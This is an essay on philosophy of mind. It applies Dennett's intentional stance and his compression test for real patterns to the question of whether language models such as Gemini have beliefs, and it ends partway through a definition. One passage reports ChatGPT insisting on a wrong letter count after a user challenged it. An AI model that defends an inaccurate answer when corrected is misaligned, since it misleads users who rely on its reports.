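# Real Patterns and Language Model Beliefs: Does Predictive Success Make Them Real?

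## Belief, prediction and how language models produce text

Belief attribution means saying that a system believes some proposition in order to predict or explain what it does. People routinely do this with one another, and they now do it with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer. Philosophers dispute whether the argument covers language models, partly because these models work by assigning probabilities to the next piece of text, and a description in those terms might explain their behaviour without referring to beliefs.

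Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, gives an everyday example. He uses several models at work, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro often seemed to him "convinced it's 2024". To test this, he asked it who leads the US Department of War. A system with that belief should find the search results suspicious, since they mention a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. Gemini answered correctly (Pete Hegseth), but the reasoning text it generated before answering matched the prediction. In response to news snippets dated 2026, it wrote, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." Questions about the leading language models, a talk show that the vice president had hosted and the surprises of 2026 all produced similar text, in which Gemini treated real events as speculation, simulation or a request for a forecast.

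One attributed belief fitted Gemini's answers to all four questions, but it did not predict everything. Kaufman nearly always got a reasonable answer in the end, so a forecaster has to add that Gemini plays along with what it takes to be a hypothetical. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had seen the same quirk during early testing. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model at first had no internet connection and accused him of trickery. Once it had access to current information, it gave the correct date and apologized, much as a person might after seeing a newspaper.

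Did Gemini believe that the year was 2024, the way someone back from a long stay at a remote research station might? Would an account that mentions only text predict its output as well, or better? Gemini's training data ran only through 2024. In text from before 2025, sentences about the events of 2026 are presumably mostly forecasts, satire or fiction. A system that continues text in the usual way would tend to produce more of the same, whether or not it had a belief about the date.

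### What it is to believe something

Philosophers usually treat belief as an attitude to a proposition, and a proposition as whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. One person can hope that it will rain while another doubts it and a third believes it. Believing something doesn't require special conviction or attention. At any given moment, an adult isn't thinking about most of what they believe, such as that there is a mug on the desk.

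Belief differs from hope and doubt in its causes and effects. On the common view, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe it in *Belief*, evidence typically causes a belief, which the believer then uses in further reasoning and which leads to action when combined with desires. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it.

Theories differ on what a system must be like to have such a state. Representationalists hold that a belief is a representation inside the believer. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and mentions it days later. On this view, something in Kai's head stored that content and helped to cause the remark. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, thought the stored items were sentences in an inner "language of thought". He and most other representationalists also require that the representation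 be available for inference and for decisions about what to do. To establish that a language model believes a proposition, a representationalist therefore wants to find a state inside the network that represents the proposition, and to show that the network uses that state.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. On this view, inner states have no direct bearing on whether a system has beliefs or what they are.

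A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the appeal of attributing beliefs based on behaviour. Rudolfo, an alien, steps off a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, though nobody knows what is inside his head. A representationalist can reply that no creature could do all this without inner representations. That may be true, but then the representations seem to matter only because they support the behaviour.

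Ned Block's "Blockhead" is a challenge to interpretationism. It is an imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. An interpretationist who goes by conversation alone seems bound to call it a believer, which many people find absurd. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that actual language models are not Blockheads. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

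Both theories are usually versions of realism, the view that beliefs exist and that statements attributing them can be literally true. Fictionalism about language models is the view that belief talk is useful, as talk about a fictional character is, but not literally true of the model. Eliminativism denies that there are any beliefs to attribute. One form holds that the word "belief", like "phlogiston", refers to nothing. A narrower form holds that language models are the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs.

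### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett compares belief attribution with two other methods of prediction. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. This always works in principle but is often impractical. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can look at the outside of an alarm clock and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock can't work as designed, for example because someone has filled it with liquid helium.

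The intentional stance is a method of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act accordingly. For example, you might predict that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that doing so could lead to the loss of its rook, which it wants to avoid.

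The predictor cannot choose which beliefs to attribute at will. Dennett's rule is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation will consist mainly of true beliefs. Gemini's supposed error about the date can be explained this way. A system that had learned about the world from text ending in 2024, and had received no later information, would have had good grounds for its mistaken belief about the year.

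Predictions from the intentional stance are coarse. A typical chess position has dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so the stance narrows the options without always identifying the move. It cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but it may well predict which side the politician will take. This matters for language models because their behaviour consists largely of words. A belief attribution predicts the gist of an answer but not its wording, while a statistical description may be meant to predict the wording itself. A fair comparison requires first specifying what the two are supposed to predict.

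Dennett uses the example of a lectern to answer the objection that anything could be treated as a believer. We could say that the lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but he argues that this gives us no new predictions. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and made up the belief and desire to fit.

A harder objection is that a better predictor might not need beliefs. Martians who were good enough at physics could calculate a stockbroker's finger movements and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett replies that they would still miss something objective, because countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He later tied the reality of such a pattern to whether it compresses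 the data. His original reply implies that exact low-level prediction does not by itself make a belief unreal, and anyone who says that a language model is "just" arithmetic needs to answer it.

Dennett thinks it is beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour shows the pattern. A separate hypothesis is that the brain contains a second pattern of roughly the same shape, with one inner item for each belief. He expected some version of this hypothesis to prove true but did not regard it as obvious. In his view, which he calls mild realism, beliefs are as real as other useful abstract patterns and need not be separate items in the head. He also allows that in some cases, such as self-deception, there is no fact about exactly what a person believes.

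### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units. Each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁). In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the sequence is "The cat sat on the", and the candidates include "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer updates the list with information from earlier tokens, and the network computes the probabilities from the last token's final list.

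At this stage the network has produced only probabilities. A separate step, called sampling, picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the sequence. The network then runs again on the longer sequence, and the steps repeat until the answer is complete. Suppose the network gives "2024" a probability of 0.7 at the point where an answer names the year. Sampling directly from the probabilities will then produce "2024" in about seven runs out of ten. Users can change those odds with a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of what a model "believes". The 0.7 is also not necessarily the model's degree of confidence that the year is 2024, because it is the probability of a token in a context, whereas what someone believes is a proposition. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that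 nobody has a reliable way to get from token probabilities to degrees of confidence.

Training sets the weights in two main phases. In pretraining, developers run the network on text and code, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of its outputs, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless responses. The resulting chatbot's text presents a fairly steady character, or persona, and users who say what "ChatGPT thinks" may well mean the persona more than the network.

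For the most advanced models, post-training also includes a stage that teaches them to write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Kaufman's quotations come from Gemini's displayed reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a trace's content and logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. It is therefore safer to treat the remark about satire as output that a good description should predict than as a record of Gemini's private thoughts.

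Some failures are easier to predict from these mechanics than from any belief. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter e in a word and then insists on its answer. The network receives tokens rather than a letter-by-letter spelling, so someone who knows the design can expect it to have trouble counting letters. Assuming that ChatGPT believes its count is right predicts the insistence rather well, although one might also predict it from the many human arguments in the training text.

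### Three meanings of "it only predicts the next token"

People who reject attributing beliefs to language models often say that a model only predicts the next token. They may mean any of three things, and each has different consequences for whether the model has beliefs.

The remark may be about the training objective, the quantity that the algorithm improved as it adjusted the weights. In that sense it is true of pretraining but leaves out post-training, which has other goals. It also describes how the network was formed. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the objective that the finished system only predicts tokens. Accurate prediction may require other abilities. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, for example, that some internal grasp of physics would help a model continue a physics textbook well.

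Others have the training text in mind. Text statistics, meaning the frequencies and co-occurrences of words in a body of text, are facts about the text whether or not anyone builds a network. The claim that they suffice to predict a model's output is empirical. It looks safe for "Curiosity killed the". "The keys to the cabinet" is less simple, because a count of neighbouring words would favour "is" after the singular "cabinet", whereas in tests of this kind modern models favour the verb that agrees with the more distant "keys". More elaborate statistics can capture that as well. Whether they describe the model better than beliefs do then depends on how elaborate they must become to match its output, and whether they are still the simpler description by that point. Explaining Gemini's reasoning by the kind of thing people wrote about 2026 before 2025 is an account of this type. It is a true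 rival pattern, because it describes the same behaviour as belief attribution and might do better.

The third meaning is the network's own computation of probabilities. In this sense the remark is true of every token a language model produces, including those in a persona's speech or a reasoning trace. Anyone who has the weights can run the computation and get the exact probabilities, so no other method can be more accurate. But like the Martians, they would need a vast calculation for each word and would not learn which differences in wording matter. The computation is also not an alternative to representationalism, because a representationalist would look for the model's beliefs in it.

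## Dennett's argument that a pattern is real if it compresses the data

Dennett's reply to the Martians assumes that the stockbroker's behaviour contains a real pattern, which physics alone doesn't pick out. In 1981 he had no precise test for telling a real pattern from an imaginary one. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) took a test from information theory, the mathematical study of how many symbols it takes to send a message. By this test, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. The test doesn't refer to minds, and much of the paper is about grids of black and white dots. In the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who co-edited a book on the idea, lists later applications by other people in physics, biology, economics and linguistics.

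### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point with no mass or colour, but it is useful for working out whether a loaded lorry will tip over. Peter Smith and Fred Dretske objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Smith thought that centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, because the Earth and the Moon are not really two point masses pulling on each other. Dretske thought they were obviously real, because the forces on all the parts of the Moon add up to one force that acts through a point.

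Dennett compares centres of gravity with an abstract object he invented, the "lost sock centre", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as any centre of gravity, and if abstract objects exist at all, it exists too. Dennett sets aside the question of whether they exist and looks at whether they are useful. Centres of gravity help scientists represent real forces, while the lost sock centre has no use. Asking whether beliefs are real, in his sense, means asking whether they are more like centres of gravity or the lost sock centre.

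Fictionalists agree that talk of beliefs is useful without accepting that beliefs are real, so Dennett needs a reason beyond usefulness to call an abstraction real. He looks for it in the data that the abstraction describes.

### Six frames of dots

Dennett's example is six pictures, or frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed every row as ten black dots, then ten white, alternating to the end, which makes five black squares with white squares between them. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise in varying amounts. Bedau and Humphreys (2008) reprint the paper in *Emergence*, with noise ratios of 25% for A, 10% for B, 25% for C, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F. The squares are almost perfect in D. In F they have vanished, and readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program produced it.

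The safest way to send a frame to someone who can't see it is to send the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. This works for every possible frame, including ones with no order. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the series itself. Dennett, conversely, says that data contain a real pattern if some description specifies them exactly and is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For frame D, such a description would state the bar-code rule and then list the few dots that break it.

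Dennett doesn't calculate how much shorter these descriptions are. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose that noise flips each dot independently with probability *p*. A receiver who knows the rule and the noise rate can expect a given dot to obey the rule with probability 1 − *p*. An efficient code uses few bits for likely outcomes and more for unlikely ones. The cost of an outcome with probability *q* is −log₂ *q* bits. At 25% noise, a dot that obeys the rule costs about 0.415 bits and an exception costs 2 bits, so the average is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.811 bits per dot. The bit map always uses 1. In general the average cost per dot is

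H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and the exceptions in a whole frame cost about 900 × H(*p*) bits.

| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before the cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

These savings depend on a good code. The obvious way to list exceptions is by position, which takes about ten bits per exception in a frame of 900 dots. This works for frame D, where nine exceptions take about 90 bits. For frame B, with about 90 exceptions, the list would be as long as the bit map, although a better code needs only 422 bits. Dennett requires only that a shorter description exist, not that anyone has found it. Otherwise, the bar code in frame B would have become real only when someone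 found the better code.

The sender also has to transmit the rule. In frame E the saving is 77 bits, less than ten characters of ordinary typed text take up, so the bar code in E passes the test only if sender and receiver share a very compact way of stating such rules. More data removes this problem, because a frame with the same noise and ten times as many dots would save about 770 bits, and the rule would be hardly any longer.

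For frame F, using the rule makes the description longer than the bit map, because listing the exceptions takes as many bits as the bit map and the rule must be stated as well. Dennett concludes that F doesn't contain the bar-code pattern, even though the bar-code program generated the frame. He thinks the phrase "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction.

Ordinary compression software gives the same kind of result. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* describes a test in which Millhouse compressed six 65 KB checkerboard images with increasing noise. The pattern gradually faded as noise increased, so the first five files compressed to 1, 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB. The sixth stayed at 65 KB because it had no pattern left to compress.

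Naming frames doesn't compress them in general. Sending the letter F takes far fewer than 900 bits, but a system that can send any frame of 900 dots needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, so the longest names would have to be as long as the bit map.

Dennett holds that a pattern exists whether or not people notice it. If someone cut the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and wrote each group as a single character, hardly anyone would suspect that the resulting string contained bar code. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Other creatures, with other senses and interests, might easily see patterns that people miss. This view of patterns lets Dennett say that beliefs are objective and also that an observer can discern them only from the intentional stance.

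### Three attitudes to noise

People need different levels of detail from a description. Someone who needs an exact copy of frame A has to send the rule and all the exceptions. Someone who cares how noisy the frame is, but not which dots are wrong, can send "bar code with 25% noise", which takes only a few bits more than the rule. A and C then count as the same pattern, though they differ dot by dot. A third person may ignore the noise and say "bar code", or remove the noise as a copy editor removes spelling mistakes.

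Belief attribution nearly always leaves out the exceptions, since it predicts the gist of an answer and not the wording. Dennett's criterion is about exact descriptions. But a rule that guesses dots better than chance will also shorten an exact description of a large enough frame, provided an efficient code records the exceptions.

Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, distinguishes noise that disrupts a once-clean signal from noise that is there from the start, like the hiss on a sound recording. The program that made the frames added the first kind. Brons argues that Dennett's argument needs the second kind, because if a clean pattern had existed first, there would be little point in asking whether it is really there. His example is Hanako, who believes that John drives a Toyota. Her idea of John consists of this and other beliefs, such as that he is tall, that he has a cat and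 that they had lunch together on Monday. The sentence "John drives a Toyota" picks out something in these beliefs and leaves out the rest, but the belief never existed in a clean form that the rest of her mind then disturbed.

I think that is the right way to read the analogy.

 

### Jones and Brown bet on the next dot

Compression is closely tied to prediction, and Dennett uses a betting story to show what happens when two people find different patterns in the same data. Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series like frame E. Jones bets on bar code every time and expects to lose about a third of his bets. Brown has found some order in the dots that Jones treats as noise, so he can often predict the exceptions. His rule is much more complicated than Jones's, but he expects to lose only about 5% of his bets.

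Brown tells Jones that what Jones calls noise is really pattern, and that plain bar code is only an appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on bar code, which would be hard if it were an illusion. He may even be getting richer than Brown, because his rule is easier to apply and lets him place more bets. Dennett doesn't specify the stakes, but if each bet were a dollar at even odds, Jones would gain 34 cents per bet on average and Brown 90 cents. Jones would then earn more than Brown if he could place three bets for each of Brown's.

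By the same arithmetic, Brown's exceptions in a frame of 900 dots would take about 258 bits to list, against 823 for Jones's. Brown's complete description is therefore shorter unless his rule takes at least 565 bits more to state. For Dennett, any description shorter than the bit map describes a real pattern, so Jones's pattern is real even if Brown's description is shorter. Which of them to use depends on how serious errors would be and how much calculation one can do.

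Scientists constantly trade accuracy for simplicity. Engineers mostly use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister 2026), which argues that Dennett's criterion cannot separate real patterns from spurious ones, gives an example from oceanography. The simplest pattern in the height of the sea is an ellipsoid, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. A more complicated pattern adds broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, which make the sea's height differ by some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka. Still finer patterns reflect tides, currents and winds. The finer patterns fit the measurements better, but nobody concludes that the ellipsoid is an illusion.

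If text statistics predict a language model's words more accurately than belief attribution does, the statistician may be in Brown's position. By Dennett's standard, that result would not make the model's beliefs unreal. A critic would have to show that attributing them gives no real advantage.

Dennett later said in a podcast interview with the physicist Carroll (2020) that a pattern is real if you can make money betting on it, and that any predictive edge is enough. He also said that a deep learning system, left running long enough, will find "patterns" in random data that then fail to predict anything. Testing a pattern by predicting new data guards against this error better than finding a concise description of data already seen.

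### The Game of Life

The dots in a frame don't do anything, so for a case closer to behaviour Dennett turns to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At each tick of time, one rule determines the next state of every cell. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick. Every other cell will be off.

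Suppose three cells in a row are on, with no others on nearby. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again. Nothing in this world is hidden or uncertain, and a patient observer can calculate its future from the physical stance without error.

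Some groups of cells appear to travel. A glider is a group of five that, after four ticks, reappears in its original shape one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves only go on and off, but at the level of gliders there are lasting objects that move, collide and meet "eaters", which can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair themselves. At this level, one can work out how many cells a glider will travel in 400 ticks by dividing by four. Doing it cell by cell means checking about 25 cells at each tick, or 10,000 in all. The shortcut works only if nothing, such as a stray piece of debris, hits the glider.

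Mathematicians have proved that one could build a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any computer program, from gliders and eaters. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see the whole machine would see a hazy glow.

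Such a machine could play chess against itself. An observer who knows that it is a computer can ignore the gliders and keep track of its symbols and internal states. If the observer also knows that it is playing chess, they can do far better by working out White's best move and predicting the stream of gliders that represents it. This replaces a calculation covering trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks with a little thought about chess. But each added assumption can introduce errors. Debris could break the machine in the middle of a game, and even an intact machine may be running a program that plays badly and doesn't choose the best move.

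The observer also needs to guess that the glow is a chess player and to know which groups of cells stand for which moves. Dennett compares this to trying to break an unfamiliar cipher. Once the observer has the key, the chess pattern is as objective as the gliders, and knowing Conway's rule completely does not remove it.

### The Martian and the telephone call

Physics offers no such practical shortcut for predicting people. You can easily predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it is hopeless to try to predict this by tracing the light to his eye and the signals through his nerves. Dennett had illustrated this contrast in *True Believers* with a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who predicts by physics alone.

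The human and the Martian both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her side of the conversation makes it clear that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation. Among other things, it has to establish that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the intersection, and her success looks like magic to the Martian.

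A member of an Oxford audience objected that the Martian could have included the human in its calculation and predicted her prediction too. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true sentence about them. He also admitted a flaw in the story, because a Martian who competes with a human is already treating her as someone with beliefs and desires. He concluded that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another.

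As with the stockbroker's order, the human's prediction covers many ways of reaching the same result, such as taking another road or stopping at another shop, while the Martian calculates only the one the car actually takes.

*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses a real case with a similar structure, in which tiny nickel spheres floating on water in an alternating magnetic field assemble themselves into "snakes". The snakes swim about and pick up loose spheres as if they were hunting. Physicists understand the process completely, yet even they find it hard not to describe the snakes as hungry. This shows that knowing the physics doesn't stop people from taking the intentional stance. It is weaker evidence that the stance picks out a real pattern, because the snakes swim erratically, and someone can feel that a snake is hunting without successfully predicting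 where it will go.

### Five positions on the reality of beliefs

Dennett uses the frames to compare his view with those of four other philosophers. Jerry Fodor, at the realist end, holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists inside the brain, as sentences in the language of thought. On this view the inner pattern is clean, and slips, accidents and observers' mistakes add noise to it, just as the program made the six frames by adding noise to a clean pattern.

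Dennett shows that a similar picture can be produced in almost the opposite way. He starts with dots scattered loosely around five evenly spaced centres, so that the dark areas shade off gradually. He then repeatedly places a narrow window on the picture at random and gives all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. This creates sharp edges without any rule for drawing them. Someone who looks closely at where the edges fall can still tell the two kinds of picture apart, but for many purposes "bar code" is the sensible description of both. He suggests that language may have a similar effect in people, turning an untidy mass of dispositions into definite sentences because words are definite. The success of belief attribution therefore neither proves nor disproves that there are sentences in the head.

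Donald Davidson is a more moderate realist. He compares different ways of reporting a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett's mild realism is weaker, because he thinks two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to one person, and predict different actions, without any deeper fact making one of them right.

Dennett's mild realism allows beliefs to have causal effects. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. Predicting the effect requires knowing what passers-by will come to believe. Dennett counts this kind of difference as causal, and experimenters can test it by changing the sign.

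Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only for the people who see it. Dennett objects that this view leaves no way to distinguish belief attribution from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. Nobody has grown rich by betting on astrological predictions, although people have by selling them.

### Churchland's bet on a better pattern

Paul Churchland takes the extreme position that there are no beliefs. He admires how well belief attribution has worked, but he claims that neuroscience will one day find a pattern so much better that everyone will drop belief talk, except perhaps in casual conversation.

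Dennett replies that neuroscience must do more than predict better than belief attribution does. A complete record of the nervous system would predict better, since it would account for everything that belief attribution treats as noise, but it would be a bit map, with no compression. A description that is barely shorter than the bit map, and takes a vast amount of work to use, gives people no reason to stop attributing beliefs, just as physics has given them no reason to stop talking about tables and chairs. To win his bet, Churchland needs a description that is more accurate and also compact, general and practical. Dennett allows that one might turn up.

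Dennett doesn't say what would happen to beliefs if a rival pattern replaced belief talk, as Churchland expects. His own criterion suggests that they would still be real, since belief attribution would still describe the data more efficiently than the bit map. It would have lost its use without becoming false. Churchland would presumably reject this. The disagreement matters for language models because a rival pattern might replace belief talk in practice without showing that belief talk had never described anything real.

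### From dots to beliefs

Dennett aims only to show that mild realism about beliefs is "quite possibly right", because a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler cases. The demonstration is strong for the simpler cases. Anyone who accepts the compression test can calculate how many bits the bar code saves in frame D, and can check that tracking a glider is a good way to predict what the cells will do. These results don't depend on who is looking, and they hold even for someone who has the full bit map or the full set of rules.

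Dennett has no such calculation for people, because nobody has a bit map of a person's behaviour, or even an agreed list of what should go into one. It might record muscle movements, words, or whole actions such as ordering shares, and compression would save a different amount in each case. Dennett instead infers that there is a pattern from how well people predict one another with so little information. The inference is good, and even Churchland accepts the predictive success it rests on. It makes mild realism plausible, but it doesn't rule out Fodor's view that beliefs are sentences in the head or Churchland's view that a better science will replace talk of beliefs. Dennett calls both views premature rather than false.

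Unlike human behavior, a language model's output is easy to list as data because it is text, and the model's token probabilities allow an exact count of bits. But we can't take for granted the long record of successful prediction that Dennett relied on in the human case.

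## Objections to the compression test and stricter replacements

Several philosophers think Dennett's test lets in too many patterns, since even a clumsy description passes if it is shorter than the bit map. A language model's beliefs could count as real because attributing them shortens the description of a long transcript by a few bits. Critics have questioned whether the test separates real patterns from spurious ones at all, and some have proposed stricter tests.

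### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister thinks no test can separate real patterns from the rest. He treats a data set E as a sum, E = A + R, where A is any pattern of the same length as the data and R is whatever remains after subtracting it. The same data can therefore be divided into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways. Frame D is bar code plus a few wrong dots, but it is also a picture of a cat plus a great many wrong dots. The line between real patterns and the rest would have to depend on something detectable in the data, not on our preferences. A rule that real patterns have less than 10% noise would fail, because someone has to choose the 10%.

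He argues that neither prediction nor compression can separate real patterns from spurious ones. If two patterns fit the old data equally well and one fits new data much worse, we have learned only that this one is noisier than we thought. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on the noise around it, so a spurious pattern may become the better way to compress the data when other causes change, even if the real cause stays in place. He concludes that all patterns are real, because the world produces all the data and so something in the world must produce each part. What one scientist discards as noise is often evidence for another. For example, astronomers ignored the lines that atmospheric ozone left in their records of starlight, but in 2005 R. Elizabeth Griffin used them to study how ozone levels had changed over the twentieth century.

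Dennett could accept much of this. The bar-code program produced frame F, and he still denies that F contains bar code, so he already allows that a cause can leave no pattern in a particular set of data. His test concerns efficient description, whereas McAllister wants to know which patterns have causes. The test also has a threshold that nobody has to choose, because at 50% noise, knowing the bar-code rule doesn't help anyone guess a dot. And nearly all of the endless ways to divide a frame into pattern and noise make its description longer. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible patterns of 900 dots has a description more than ten bits shorter than its bit map, because there are too few short descriptions for the rest. Someone who subtracts a typical pattern from frame D must send about 900 bits for the pattern and about 900 more for the remainder.

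If McAllister is right, the belief that it is 2024 is a real pattern in Gemini's output, and the belief that it is 1650 is also a real pattern, but with much more noise. We would then learn almost nothing from calling a model's belief real, and would have to ask how often each attribution is wrong.

### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(S), the length of the shortest program that outputs the string S. Someone could invent a programming language in which the single digit 1 prints frame F, which is pure noise. F would then compress to one bit.

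Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, give the usual reply. For any two programming languages there is a constant *c* such that

|K₁(S) − K₂(S)| ≤ *c*

for every string S. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. A translator for the rigged language would have to contain frame F, so the 900 bits have only moved from the description into the language. Requiring the language itself to be small prevents the trick. Like the cost of stating the bar-code rule, the constant hardly matters for a large data set but can decide the result for one as small as frame E.

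Another difficulty is that no program can compute K for every string. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses a substitute that people can calculate, which adds the length of a model M to the length of the data D given that model:

L(M) + L(D|M)

His example is the string 0110111001101110. The rule "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, while "repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two wrong. To keep things simple, he counts one bit per error and nothing for the instruction to repeat, so the totals are 12 and 10 bits, both less than the 16 bits needed to list the string. But the receiver also needs to know where the errors are, and naming one of sixteen positions takes 4 bits. With 4 bits per error, the totals are 42 and 16, so neither rule saves anything. A comparison can also only find the best description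 among those someone has thought of, and his candidates leave out "repeat 01101110 twice", which takes 8 bits and makes no errors.

"Gemini believes that it is 2024" is a short description for someone who speaks English and knows how believers behave. A statistical description also relies on background knowledge, such as what people wrote before 2025. A fair comparison has to count background knowledge toward the length of both descriptions or neither, and has to cover enough output that the remaining differences in coding don't matter.

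### Patterns that a better pattern makes redundant

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to avoid two consequences of Dennett's test: that there are a vast number of real patterns, and that which ones are real depends on how much noise an observer will tolerate. They require a real pattern to be projectible, which means that it lets us calculate cases nobody has yet observed. They also require that no simpler pattern make it redundant. They measure simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program takes to produce a string. Suñé and Martínez replace this with Kolmogorov complexity and restate the definition. In their version, a pattern P is real exactly when some data set D meets two conditions:

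(i) K(D) − K(D|P) > 0, and

(ii) K(Q) ≥ K(P) for every Q with K(D|Q) = 0.

Here K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D given P as input, ignoring small constants. K(D) − K(D|P) is the number of bits that having P saves. Condition (i) is close to Dennett's own test. Condition (ii) excludes P if a simpler pattern is enough to reproduce all the data.

Ladyman and Ross insisted on several unobserved cases to rule out trivial rules of the form "given this input, produce that output". Suñé and Martínez point out that a long enough list of such rules would still pass, much as Blockhead can answer any question in its database. They therefore require the machine doing the calculation to be very small, so that it has no room to store the answers.

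For a language model, projectibility means that an attributed belief must predict answers to questions that were not used to choose it. Kaufman's further questions to Gemini were a small test of this.

McAllister objects that the redundancy condition leaves at most one real pattern in each data set, and that nobody has given a reason to expect only one. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in sea height and attribute them to different causes. Suñé and Martínez object that the condition is too permissive, because it admits patterns that are mostly junk. They imagine three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of 200 megabytes each. Joining them makes A, and two copies of A make the data set D, which is 1,200 megabytes long and compresses to about 600. A₁ is a real pattern in D, since it occurs twice and knowing it saves about 200 megabytes. Adding 200 megabytes of irrelevant random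 digits to A₁ produces Q, which saves just as much. Nothing shorter than about 600 megabytes can reproduce D, so no simpler pattern disqualifies Q, and it also counts as real.

Their own definition removes Q. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

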